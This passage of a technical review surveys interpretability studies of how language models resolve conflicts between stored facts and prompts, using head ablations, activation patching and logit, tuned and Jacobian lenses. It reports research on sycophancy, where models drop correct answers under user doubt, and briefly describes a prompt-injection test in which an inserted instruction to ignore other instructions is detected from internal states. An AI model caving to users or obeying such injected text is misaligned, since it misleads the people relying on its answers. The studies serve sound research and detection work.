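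A head's role can depend on how the prompt presents the false claim, even for the same kind of fact. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) ranked the heads of Gemma-2B by how much removing them changed the answer after a single false sentence. For two of the top four, the effect reversed when a coherent paragraph supported the false claim. Removing one of these heads raised the prompted answer's probability by 0.13 after the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the paragraph.

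The effects of removing individual heads were not additive. With the paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each removal changes the residual stream that later heads read, so a later head may behave differently once earlier ones are gone.

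The wording of the question can affect the answer more than any of these heads. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capital-city experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. After the false sentence, Qwen3-14B never preferred the stored capital when the prompt continued in the original question format, but preferred it 95% of the time when it continued "Of course, the capital of [country] is". In all the model families, the logit lens separated the two answers clearly only in the second half of the layers. They didn't look for the heads responsible, so we don't know whether the same heads act under both wordings. But because changing the wording can reverse the result, a head that favours London in one format is weak evidence of a general preference for context over memory.

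### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

Ortu and colleagues used prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small normally completes the plain sentence with "Apple", but after a false sentence like this one, it ranked the false word above the true one in 96% of 10,000 cases. Several heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly raised the false word relative to the true one. Two heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, had the opposite effect and provided about 70% of all the direct support for the true word over the false one.

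Both heads attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit more than any other head did, by 1.13 and 1.05 on average. They did not retrieve "Apple" from the word "iPhone" or give it any special boost. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, or about 350 fewer true answers in 10,000 prompts. On nearly all the other prompts, the heads lowered the false word's logit, but the model still gave that word as its answer.

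McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already described how L10H7 works on ordinary web text. For example, in the phrase "All's fair in love and war", earlier layers predict "love" after "and" because it has just occurred. L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism doesn't depend on whether the copied word is true. When they removed everything the head does except attending to words the model is already predicting and lowering the logits of those same words, what remained reproduced 76.9% of the head's effect on the output.

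The mechanism also explains some self-repair. Removing a head that copies a word leaves L10H7 with less to suppress, so the word's logit falls by less than the copying head's direct effect. When McDougall and colleagues removed the main copying heads in a task where GPT-2 small chooses between two names, L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

Ortu and colleagues found that multiplying by 5 the attention weights from the last position to the false word in L10H7 and L11H10 raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such heads suppress only false words or any copied word by replacing the false word in the first sentence with the true one. If the heads suppress only false words, strengthening them should not make true answers rarer in this case, but it did. With the weights multiplied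 by 10, GPT-2 gave the true word less than 70% of the time. Pythia-6.9B, in which they strengthened three similar heads, also fell below 70% and mostly answered "the" or "also" in the remaining cases.

A factor of 10 is far outside normal operation, so this test alone doesn't show what the heads usually do. The work on web text does show this for L10H7, because it covers the head at its normal strength. The evidence for general copy suppression is weaker in the Pythia model.

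Campregher and colleagues also found that many of the true answers gained by strengthening the heads may not come from memory. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject itself contained the answer, as "Apple A5" contains "Apple". With the weights multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true word in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. In 45% of those others, it gave neither the true nor the false word. So once the heads had suppressed the false word "Google", the model may have copied "Apple" from the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, the gap was much smaller, and strengthening the heads raised true answers from about 30% to 40% even when the subject didn't contain the answer.

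The grammar of the prompt also had a large effect. Changing the first sentence to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." raised the number of true answers from 412 to 2,186 out of 10,000 without any intervention. The second sentence no longer repeated the first one verbatim, which probably weakened the tendency to copy.

### What this means for a late reversal

A head that suppresses copying, regardless of whether the copied statement is true, can make it look as if the model's knowledge has overruled a false statement. Suppose a prompt says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the lens shows Sydney ahead until a late layer puts Canberra first. A researcher might then run the same prompt with a true statement and find no reversal. The head can produce both results. In the toy example below, copying adds 4 to the score of whichever city the prompt names, and the head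 then subtracts 3 from it.

| | Prompt names Sydney | Prompt names Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Stored preference | Canberra 10, Sydney 8 | Canberra 10, Sydney 8 |
| After copying | Canberra 10, Sydney 12 | Canberra 14, Sydney 8 |
| After the late head | Canberra 10, Sydney 9 | Canberra 11, Sydney 8 |

The head lowers the logit of the copied city in both columns, Sydney after the false statement and Canberra after the true one, but the answer changes only after the false statement. Stored knowledge still matters because it determines which answer ranks next once the copied one is lowered. But the late layer does not compare the statement with the truth. Applying head attribution to both prompts and examining each city's logit separately would show this.

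Models other than GPT-2 also suppress repeated words. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) searched Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 1 billion parameters, for the head that did most to favour the correct name over a repeated one. In each model, this head attended strongly to the repeated name. Such heads develop later in training than copying does.

But in larger models, one or two heads may not be enough to explain the choice. When Campregher and colleagues sorted the prompts by type of answer, the main heads in GPT-2 varied in strength but always favoured the same side. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads were influential for one type and nearly irrelevant for another. L24H5 favoured the false word when the answer was a location and the true word when it was a language. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.78 but averaged only 0.03, so a search by average score over the whole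 dataset would have missed it. There is no simple trend with scale, since these two models differ in more than size, and Dotsinski and colleagues' reproduction on Llama 3.1 8B found less specialisation among heads.

### When the late change is part of the task

A model may also change its answer late because the task has a second step. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums with every result one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. The ordinary sum is 6, but the examples imply 7. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B followed the pattern 86% of the time.

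They searched for the heads responsible using path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a replaced vector act only along a chosen route through the model. The replacement vectors came from prompts with ordinary sums. This led to three groups of heads, for which they propose the following roles:

- At each example's answer, one group looks back to the equals sign, where the model has already prepared the ordinary sum, and registers that the printed answer is different.
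- At the final equals sign, a second group attends to the earlier answers and adds the "plus one".
- In the last two layers, a third group combines the results.

The second group is six heads between layers 25 and 39 of the model's 42. When Ye and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from ordinary sums, accuracy on the shifted task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. To see what the heads contribute, the researchers added the heads' outputs to a much simpler prompt, "2=2" followed by "3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head raised the score of the next number up, another raised the scores of all larger digits, and weaker heads outside the six lowered the score of the original number or the one below it. These effects amounted to adding one only when combined.

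The logit lens results are consistent with this. The scores for 6 and 7 were similar under the shifted and the ordinary examples until about layer 25. After layer 38, the score of 6 fell sharply relative to that of 7, but only with the shifted examples. These examples define a new task whose right answer is 7, and on this account the model uses the ordinary sum to compute the final answer. The curves alone might suggest instead that the model knew the correct sum and that the false examples overrode it at the end.

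One way to test whether the model uses an intermediate answer to compute the final one, or whether the two compete, is to change the intermediate answer. If the model computes 7 by adding one to 6, replacing the internal 6 with an 8 should make it answer 9. If the examples support 7 independently of the 6, the answer should stay at 7. Removing the late heads can't distinguish these cases, because the earlier answer would reappear in both.

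The distinction matters for experiments with false worked examples, where some late heads copy the wrong labels. Ye and colleagues suggest that these tasks involve the same two steps, with the model first classifying the text and then swapping the labels as the examples indicate. They warn that disabling the late heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities. The six heads in Gemma also contributed to decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and to addition in base 8.

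Suppression can also be a step in a task. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes heads in a model that fills in Sudoku grids. Each head lowers the scores of digits that already appear in its part of the grid. The rules of Sudoku exclude those digits, so lowering their scores doesn't amount to rejecting a belief.

### What the feed-forward layers add

Most of these studies examine the heads more closely than the feed-forward layers. Ortu and colleagues found that attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers to the gap between "Google" and "Apple" in almost every layer of GPT-2 small. However, they measured this at the last position, where the model answers. At the subject's position in the second sentence, the first feed-forward layer raised the true word's average logit from 0.9 to 1.93. If a head later carries this information to the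 last position, the contribution measured there will be attributed to the head, even though a feed-forward layer retrieved the fact.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied models that process both images and text. It found that when an image contradicted common knowledge, attention favoured what the image showed, while feed-forward layers favoured what the model had learned in training. This agrees with the studies of forbidden words and letter counting, in which late feed-forward layers raised the score of the habitual answer. These results don't show that feed-forward layers always favour the stored answer.

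Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found feed-forward neurons that help replace the original answer when a question is negated. They asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid would be acceptable. The eight models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, still gave the original answer in 37–71% of the cases where they had answered the plain question correctly.

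Yoon and colleagues scored each feed-forward neuron in the cases where Gemma 3-12B did change its answer. They multiplied how much the word "not" changed the neuron's activation by how strongly the gap between the new and old answers responds to that activation. This score includes the neuron's estimated effect through later layers, which a direct effect leaves out. The top 1% of neurons accounted for about 40% of the total positive score. Resetting these neurons to their values without "not" changed the model's preference between the two answers more than resetting randomly chosen neurons did.

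The neurons promoted particular alternatives, such as Paris. Some heads attended less to "Spain" and so gave Madrid less support, while others attended more to "the capital of", which kept the answer within the category of cities. Because the heads retrieve less of the original answer in the first place, the model seems to prevent that answer more than reverse it late. The preference for certain alternatives can also cause errors. If the model tends to substitute Paris, it is more likely to fail when asked what is *not* the capital of France.

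The word "not" shifted the vector at the last position in much the same direction whatever the question. Subtracting this average shift at around layer 25 brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The intervention made the model ignore the word "not", but someone who saw only that Madrid had returned might think it had recovered a correct answer the model was suppressing.

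## Experiments that remove or replace late computation

If late layers override an answer that the model already had, removing those layers should bring the answer back. Switching off all the late layers at once only repeats the logit lens reading, so it is no stronger a test than a layer trajectory, even though the researcher changes the computation and observes the output. More selective interventions add evidence, but they have other problems.

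### What removal and replacement can test

Suppose an attention head's output carries three pieces of information: the answer is a city, the text is in English, and the user mentioned Sydney. Setting the output to zero removes all three, so a change in the answer doesn't show which one mattered. Replacing it with the same head's output from a matched prompt that doesn't mention Sydney changes only the third. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends replacement for this reason, and because zeros and averages tend to push the model further from its normal internal states.

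The result can also depend on which run we copy from. Suppose two heads each copy the user's remark, and one copy is enough to make the model answer Sydney. If we take the run with the remark and replace either head's output with its output from the plain run, the answer stays Sydney, because the other head still copies the remark. If we instead insert either head's output from the run with the remark into the plain run, the answer changes to Sydney. The first replacement does not reveal the effect of either head because neither is necessary for the error, though each is sufficient to cause it.

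Most experiments change one component at a time. If patching a late head shifts the margin between two answers by 0.5, the same patch might have a different effect after a change to an earlier head that feeds it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that single replacements generally can't test this. It proposes changing the earlier head, then running the model once with the late head's normal output and once with its replacement. In a GPT-2 circuit that chooses between two names, the late head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so in this case the single measurement was still a good estimate after the earlier head changed.

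An intervention can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model never uses on ordinary text. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The routes stayed inactive on every test prompt, but unusual internal states could activate them. The risk was greatest when an algorithm searched for a direction in the vector that would produce the desired answer. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81–100% of the algorithm's successes depended mainly on planted routes that were visible in single neurons. Liu and Chen found almost no successes that relied on abnormal activity in single neurons in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but about 30% of one restricted search's successes in Qwen2.5-7B relied on it.

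Finally, a replacement made too late replaces only the output, as in the last-layer swap by Wang and colleagues. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, made a more informative swap in the middle layers. One of their prompts asks for the city in a story. Another contains a story about Bob in Paris but asks something else. When they moved the middle-layer vector at the last position from the first prompt to the second, the model answered "Paris". The vector had carried over the question, and later layers looked up the answer in the new story. Neither prompt normally produces this answer, so the swap didn't just copy an output. This worked in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. A swap in later layers only transfers the first prompt's finished answer.

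In Llama-3.1-8B, *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found that even well-timed swaps of the whole vector showed only the latest layer at which a replacement still worked. The swaps did not show which attention layers had brought the information in, or that layer 24 suppressed an answer.

### False examples and stopping early

Halawi and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with late layers in 2023. They gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with the labels permuted, so that every positive review might be labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". The 14 datasets covered tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics. With 40 examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate than with correct labels. On tasks with more than two labels, its errors increasingly matched the label that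 the false pattern implied, so it was following the examples and not just getting confused.

They then read each layer with the logit lens. In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy rose about equally with correct and permuted labels. Between layers 13 and 14, the two accuracies separated on all but two datasets, and accuracy with permuted labels fell from there on. Halawi and colleagues call the point of separation the *critical layer* and the later decline *overthinking*. The critical layer was layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

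Setting the output of every GPT-J layer after the 16th to zero raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% when the examples had permuted labels, and lowered it only from 65.5% to 64.0% when the labels were correct. Guessing would score roughly 36% on this mix of tasks, which have between two and fourteen labels. With permuted labels, the full model was therefore hardly better than guessing, while the shortened model was clearly better.

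However, this result can't confirm what the lens reading suggests about the late layers, because the two are the same measurement. GPT-J has 28 layers. If layers 17 to 28 add nothing, the model decodes the residual stream from layer 16, which is what the logit lens does. The experiment does show that stopping early would help in practice.

Halawi and colleagues also zeroed only the attention heads or only the feed-forward layers after the cut. These tests do add information, because the other late components keep running. The table shows the accuracy (%) of three models with permuted labels.

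| Set to zero in the late layers | GPT-J | GPT2-XL | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 47.7 | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| Heads only | 47.6 | 46.1 | 44.4 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 38.0 | 42.9 | 44.8 |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads gives almost the whole improvement, and removing the feed-forward layers gives almost none. This makes sense if the late heads bring in the false labels from the examples. The evidence from the other two models is weaker, because each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points and only GPT-J's gain is far outside that range. The late decline is more general than these gains suggest, since in Llama-2-7B the reading at layer 19 beat the final output on all 14 datasets.

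To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues used a toy task in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. With permuted labels, the examples might label "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport". They looked for *false induction heads*, which, when the model classified "beet", attended more to the labels of the other plants than to those of animals or sports. Zeroing the five GPT-J heads that did this most, about 1% of the total, shrank the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correct labels hardly changed. They chose the heads on the toy task, so they couldn't have fitted the choice to the real datasets.

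Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy with false labels, and sometimes widened the gap. This control is useful but seems to rest on a single random draw. The effect of removing the selected heads also varied between datasets. When only half the examples had false labels, removal closed 66% of the gap on a poetry dataset but widened it by 20% on a logical inference dataset.

On average, the selected heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. In 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The 6.5 figure is not the amount that the selected heads add to the model's final scores, because Halawi and colleagues normalised each head's output by itself, which can make a small contribution look large. They also warn that zeroing a head may put the model in an abnormal state, and suggest using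 average outputs instead.

Halawi and colleagues tested whether false examples override a model's knowledge or simply teach it a new meaning for the labels. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in one sentiment dataset with "A" and "B". Neither letter is the true label for a positive review, so a model that learns the permuted labels perfectly will score 0% without misjudging any reviews. Accuracy still fell in the late layers with the letters, so a late decline is not enough to show that a model lost a correct answer. Before the decline, however, the readings were better than guessing only with the real words. This early advantage is better evidence for stored knowledge, though the test covers just one dataset.

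### A correct reading for only one of two answers

*In-Context Fixation* reports a larger reversal. The prompt gives eight examples that all have the same label, such as "cat", and then describes an animal that barks and fetches sticks. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters answered "dog" on at most 12% of such items. In Llama-3.2-1B, the correct answer leads in nearly all lens readings at layers 9 to 11 and in none by layer 14. The paper concludes from this that the model computes the correct answer in its middle layers and then overrides it.

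But this analysis uses only items whose answer is "dog", and counts a reading as correct when "dog" is more probable than "cat". If layers 9 to 11 always gave "dog" a slightly higher logit than "cat", whatever the text described, they would score 100% on these items and 0% on cat items without containing any information about the animal.

The paper argues that comparison with a control prompt, which has equal numbers of both labels, removes any such bias because both conditions use the same lens and the same words. The comparison removes a shared bias from the difference between the two conditions, but at layers 9 to 11 there is almost no difference, since both readings are close to 100%. A constant preference for "dog" would produce that result. It would also help explain why the control reading falls to 49% at the end, although nothing in that prompt favours "cat".

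An appendix reverses the roles by giving cat items after eight examples labelled "dog". Accuracy was 0% in three Pythia models and 10% in a larger one, so the labels can override either answer. But these figures are for final outputs, and the paper reports no layer readings for cat items. If readings from Llama's middle layers were also nearly 100% correct on those items, that would rule out a constant preference for "dog". Calibrated accuracy, which the 2023 study used, would also have revealed such a preference, because a model that always favours one answer scores no better than guessing on that measure.

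The paper's patching experiments show more clearly where the labels act. For each item, the researchers copied attention outputs at the last position from the control prompt into the prompt with eight "cat" labels. In Pythia-1B, doing this at layers 7, 10 and 11 raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the control. By the paper's measure, this recovered 98.4% of the gap. The choice of layers mattered, since the average recovery across all 560 possible sets of three layers was only 18%.

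This experiment can't show that the model already had the answer "dog" before the labels overrode it. Half of the examples in the control prompt have the label "dog", so the inserted outputs may have introduced that word. A better test is to remove the harmful influence without inserting anything from another prompt. When the researchers zeroed the heads that contributed most to "cat", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy on the control prompt fell. Other heads may have compensated, as the researchers suggest, but the result would be the same if the model had never computed the correct answer.

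In Llama, the patching results also fit poorly with an override that begins after layer 11. Replacing the attention outputs at layers 9, 14 and 15 recovered 42% of the gap, and adding layers 7 and 10 raised this to 89%. The labels therefore already had an effect at layers where the lens still favoured "dog". Replacing the outputs at all 16 layers was guaranteed to recover 100%, because the two prompts end with the same token and replacing everything that attention adds at that position reproduces the control run.

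Another experiment in the paper suggests the model may have inferred a different task. When the examples used nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex" as labels, four models gave these words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. They seem to have treated the labels in the examples as the list of allowed answers. Eight "cat" labels would then define a task whose answer is always "cat", and a model could give that answer without ever being about to say "dog".

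### When late layers repair the answer

Deng describes the opposite case, in which the middle layers favour the wrong answer and the late layers correct it, so stopping the model early would lose the correction. The study covers 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and its test set includes the 278 negation pairs and 200 pairs that swap who acts and who is acted upon. The models' final answers were right for at least 97% of the negation pairs.

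To test whether the late layers were necessary, Deng reduced the contribution of the last 15% of layers to a half, a quarter or zero. At zero, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the negation set fell only from 98% to 95%. Deng then divided the items into thirds by how far their middle-layer readings had dipped towards the wrong answer in the intact model, and counted how many answers flipped in each third.

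| Model and task | Flips among the deepest dips | Flips among the shallowest dips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, negation | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, swapped roles | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0% |

Deng takes this as causal confirmation that the late layers rescue the answer. But as in the GPT-J experiment, setting the late contribution to zero turns the output into a logit lens reading, here at about 85% of the model's depth. Deng's search for dips includes this layer. If an item flips, its reading there must have favored the wrong answer, which counts as a dip. Some of the difference between the thirds therefore follows from how Deng defined them.

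Removing the late layers also can't show whether they corrected a wrong preference or translated a correct one into the coordinates of the output. Deng's transplants help separate the two, because the receiving model runs its own later layers on the middle-layer vector. With transplants, Llama's dip on the negation set almost disappeared, so most of it was a translation problem. Yet removing Llama's late layers still flipped some answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, transplants gave a dip of 0.16 on the negation set and 0.47 on the pairs with swapped roles, so its middle-layer vectors did push towards the wrong answer. Llama's dip was also clearer on swapped roles, at 0.29.

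Transplanting a vector into a neutral prompt also has a limitation, because late attention heads can no longer attend to the words of the original prompt. If the transplanted vector produces the wrong answer, it might represent a wrong choice, or it might only lack information that the model normally retrieves in later layers.

Deng's compression experiments avoid the circularity because they leave the late layers in place. Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one that keeps only its strongest directions. When Deng compressed the late feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the items that flipped had about twice the average dip of those that didn't (0.99 against 0.48 before instruction tuning). The dip didn't predict which items flipped when Deng instead rounded the weights in all layers to three bits, which is evidence against the explanation that the flipped items were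 simply the ones the model found hardest. In a milder rounding test, the size of the final margin predicted flips better than the dip did.

Items with deep dips were also more likely to flip when Deng removed half of the units in the middle feed-forward layers. This suggests that the dip partly measures how much an answer depends on several layers working together, as well as whether the last layers correct it.

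Training can change the dip without visibly changing the answers. Deng trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B only to give correct answers, and another with an added penalty when middle-layer readings favoured the wrong answer. Both reached 100% accuracy on new examples. The dip measured by transplant rose from 0.129 to 0.360 in the first copy and fell to 0.043 in the second. In a similar experiment with the 7B model, accuracy after compressing the middle layers averaged 94.3% with the penalty and 87.2% without it. Accuracy was higher with the penalty in all three repetitions, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

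Instruction tuning deepened the dip in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters but slightly reduced it in Llama-3-8B, so instruction tuning alone does not explain the dip. An early lead for the wrong answer and the risk of stopping early therefore depend on the model as well as the task.

### Changing sycophancy before the last layers

Studies that try to reduce sycophancy often intervene well before the late layers where the wrong answer becomes readable. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then replied with mild doubt, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They defined the sycophancy rate as the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after this reply.

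They trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was right 99.6% of the time. They then *steered* the model with the directions the probes had learned, adding a multiple of a direction to a component's output while the model ran. The table shows the resulting sycophancy rates.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
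|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in feed-forward layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering worked best in a small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers. In Llama, steering along a random direction lowered the rate by 9 points, so only about 18 of the 27 points are specific to the probe direction. The effect also carried over unevenly to other questions. In Gemma, it was 7.6 points on MMLU exam questions but only 0.9 on a set of science questions.

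A probe on the residual stream was almost perfect, yet steering along its direction left Gemma's sycophancy rate unchanged, so a good probe may reveal little about causes. One possible reason is that the probe learned to recognise apologies. The training conversations included the model's second reply, which often opened with an apology when the model gave in. The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and to these apologies, so they may carry this information to the position where the model writes its new answer.

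When Pandey silenced a small set of heads that signal whether a statement is wrong, Gemma-2-2B's sycophancy rate rose from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. The model evidently uses this signal to resist false claims. But the increase comes from cases in which the intact model did not agree with the user, so the experiment explains how the model resists better than it explains the 28% of cases in which it gave in with these heads intact.

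A single feed-forward layer can also have a large effect. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël studied 11 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In 10 of them, Noël found one feed-forward weight matrix whose most strongly amplified direction controlled sycophancy. Noël's companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports that weakening this direction lowered the sycophancy rate by 31 to 77 points, and strengthening it raised the rate by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. Changing a single layer failed in Mistral-7B-v0.3, as Noël had predicted from the model's weights.

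These are large effects, but the strongest direction of a feed-forward matrix probably serves many purposes. Noël reports that weakening this direction aggressively also affected the models' other abilities. The result shows that the matrix can control sycophancy, but not that the decision to agree arises there.

Here too, a direction can be sufficient to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) identified directions for several forms of sycophancy. Adding them to the model's state on neutral prompts produced most of the expected behaviour, up to 98% for one form, but removing them from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%. The models apparently carried the same information in other directions too, much like the two heads that both copy the remark about Sydney.

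Genadi and colleagues, who added a probe direction to a layer's output, got little effect from feed-forward layers, while Noël, who changed the weights, got a large one. The pressure also differed, since the user states a false belief in Noël's work but only expresses doubt in the other study. Both interventions could still act on the same chain of events, in which a middle-layer head picks up the user's words, a feed-forward layer responds to them, and the wrong answer becomes readable several layers later. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a related distinction between the parameters that produce information and the place where that information starts to affect the output, which activation patching finds.

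A researcher could test for a shared chain by applying both interventions to one model. If the heads affect the answer only through that feed-forward matrix, steering them should do little once the matrix no longer responds to the user's opinion. If steering still helps, the opinion must also reach the answer by another route. The logit lens might show the same late rise of the wrong answer with or without this second route.

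## The same layers read with other decoders

The logit lens treats a middle layer's vector as if it already used the last layer's coordinates. If that assumption is wrong, the lens may show an override that didn't happen in the model. Researchers can check by reading the same vectors with other decoders. If several decoders show the override, it is unlikely to come from one decoder's errors. An override that disappears under another decoder could still be real, because some decoders predict what later layers will do.

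### A lens trained to match the output

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 because the logit lens failed on several models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top-ranked token was often the input token at that position in more than half of the layers.

They also found that the readings systematically favour some words. They averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once using a layer's readings and once using the final output. An unbiased lens would give the same averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

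A bias in the lens can look like an override. If the lens gives "Sydney" too little probability at layer 20 regardless of the text, the probability of "Sydney" will rise in later layers on almost every prompt. Comparing matched prompts removes only the part of this error that is constant across prompts.

One cause is drift. The way the vector's coordinates vary together changes from layer to layer, often sharply at the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer:

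softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the constant b_l stands in for what the skipped layers add on average. Training leaves the model unchanged. It starts with the logit lens and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimize the KL divergence between the reading and the model's final output. Because the lens is trained to match the model's output rather than the correct answer, it is unlikely to learn facts that the model lacks.

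A learned decoder could rely on features that the model ignores. To test this for the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's reading, then removed the same directions inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and the model were closely related (rank correlation 0.89), and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the ten most important directions with values from other texts. The tuned lens's reading then shifted more like the model's final output than the logit lens's reading did. These results suggest that the tuned lens reads features that affect the output, but its top word at a layer need not be an answer the model would give there.

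Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to repeat Halawi and colleagues' experiment with false worked examples, and found the same early rise and late fall in accuracy in BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B. On a dataset about how sentences relate in meaning, calibrated accuracy with false examples peaked at about 0.40–0.45 in an early layer and then fell to chance. Because the logit lens works poorly on these models, the experiment replicates the finding on new models but doesn't compare the two lenses on the same vectors.

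In another test, Pythia 12B received prompts with an inserted instruction to ignore all other instructions and print a wrong answer. A detector trained only on normal tuned-lens trajectories identified the altered prompts almost perfectly on five of nine question sets. Logit lens trajectories worked less well on most sets. A detector that used a single middle layer's vector, without any lens, performed about as well overall as the tuned-lens detector, so an override can be detected without tracking how the model's answer changes across layers.

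### Why a better predictor can hide an override

A decoder trained to predict the final output may show the final answer too early. Suppose a toy model's residual stream has three coordinates: Canberra's score, Sydney's score, and a mark that equals 1 when the user has suggested Sydney. At layer 20 the vector is (2, 1, 1). In the last layers, attention heads read the user's remark from earlier in the prompt and add 3 to Sydney's score, so the stream ends at (2, 4, 1).

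At layer 20, the logit lens shows Canberra ahead by 1. A tuned lens trained on many such prompts learns that Sydney ends up 3 higher whenever the mark is present, so it adds the 3 at layer 20 and puts Sydney ahead before the model does. The tuned lens's trajectory therefore doesn't show the late reversal, although it still happens in the model. In practice, researchers usually train tuned lenses on ordinary text, which may contain too few examples of mistaken users for the lens to learn this shortcut.

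Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found similar shortcuts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They number its layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. To answer "red" to one question, the model first had to identify Mars. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" only in the lower ranks.

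The tuned lens has a different problem in roughly the first third of the model. There, nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_l, which is the same for every prompt. A word that leads early in a tuned-lens trajectory may do so only because it is common. This could partly explain why Gupta and colleagues, who used the tuned lens, found that the first layer mostly favoured very common words.

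### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed another correction, the Jacobian lens, which they base on cause and effect instead of prediction. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the output per unit of a very small change in one coordinate of the input. Here the input is the vector at layer l and position t, and the output is the final vector at position t′, which can be the same position or a later one. The lens uses the average

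J_l = E[∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t)],

taken over prompts, over positions t and over all positions t′ from t onward. The reading is then

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l)).

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. Averaging keeps the effects of the vector that recur across many texts and reduces those specific to a single passage. Since t′ includes later positions, a word can score highly because the vector tends to make the model write it later.

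If J_l is the identity matrix I, the formula becomes the logit lens. Within one position, the residual stream carries every vector unchanged to the final layer, which contributes I to the Jacobian. The later layers' responses contribute the rest, which the logit lens leaves out.

In the toy example, the mark has no effect of its own, because the heads fetch the remark from earlier positions. The Jacobian lens would give the mark no weight and correctly show Canberra ahead at layer 20. But if the late layers added 3 to Sydney *because of* the mark, the Jacobian would include this effect, and the lens would show Sydney ahead too early, like the tuned lens. Using causes instead of correlations prevents some shortcuts, but the lens can still show the effects of later layers too early when those layers respond to a feature in a regular way.

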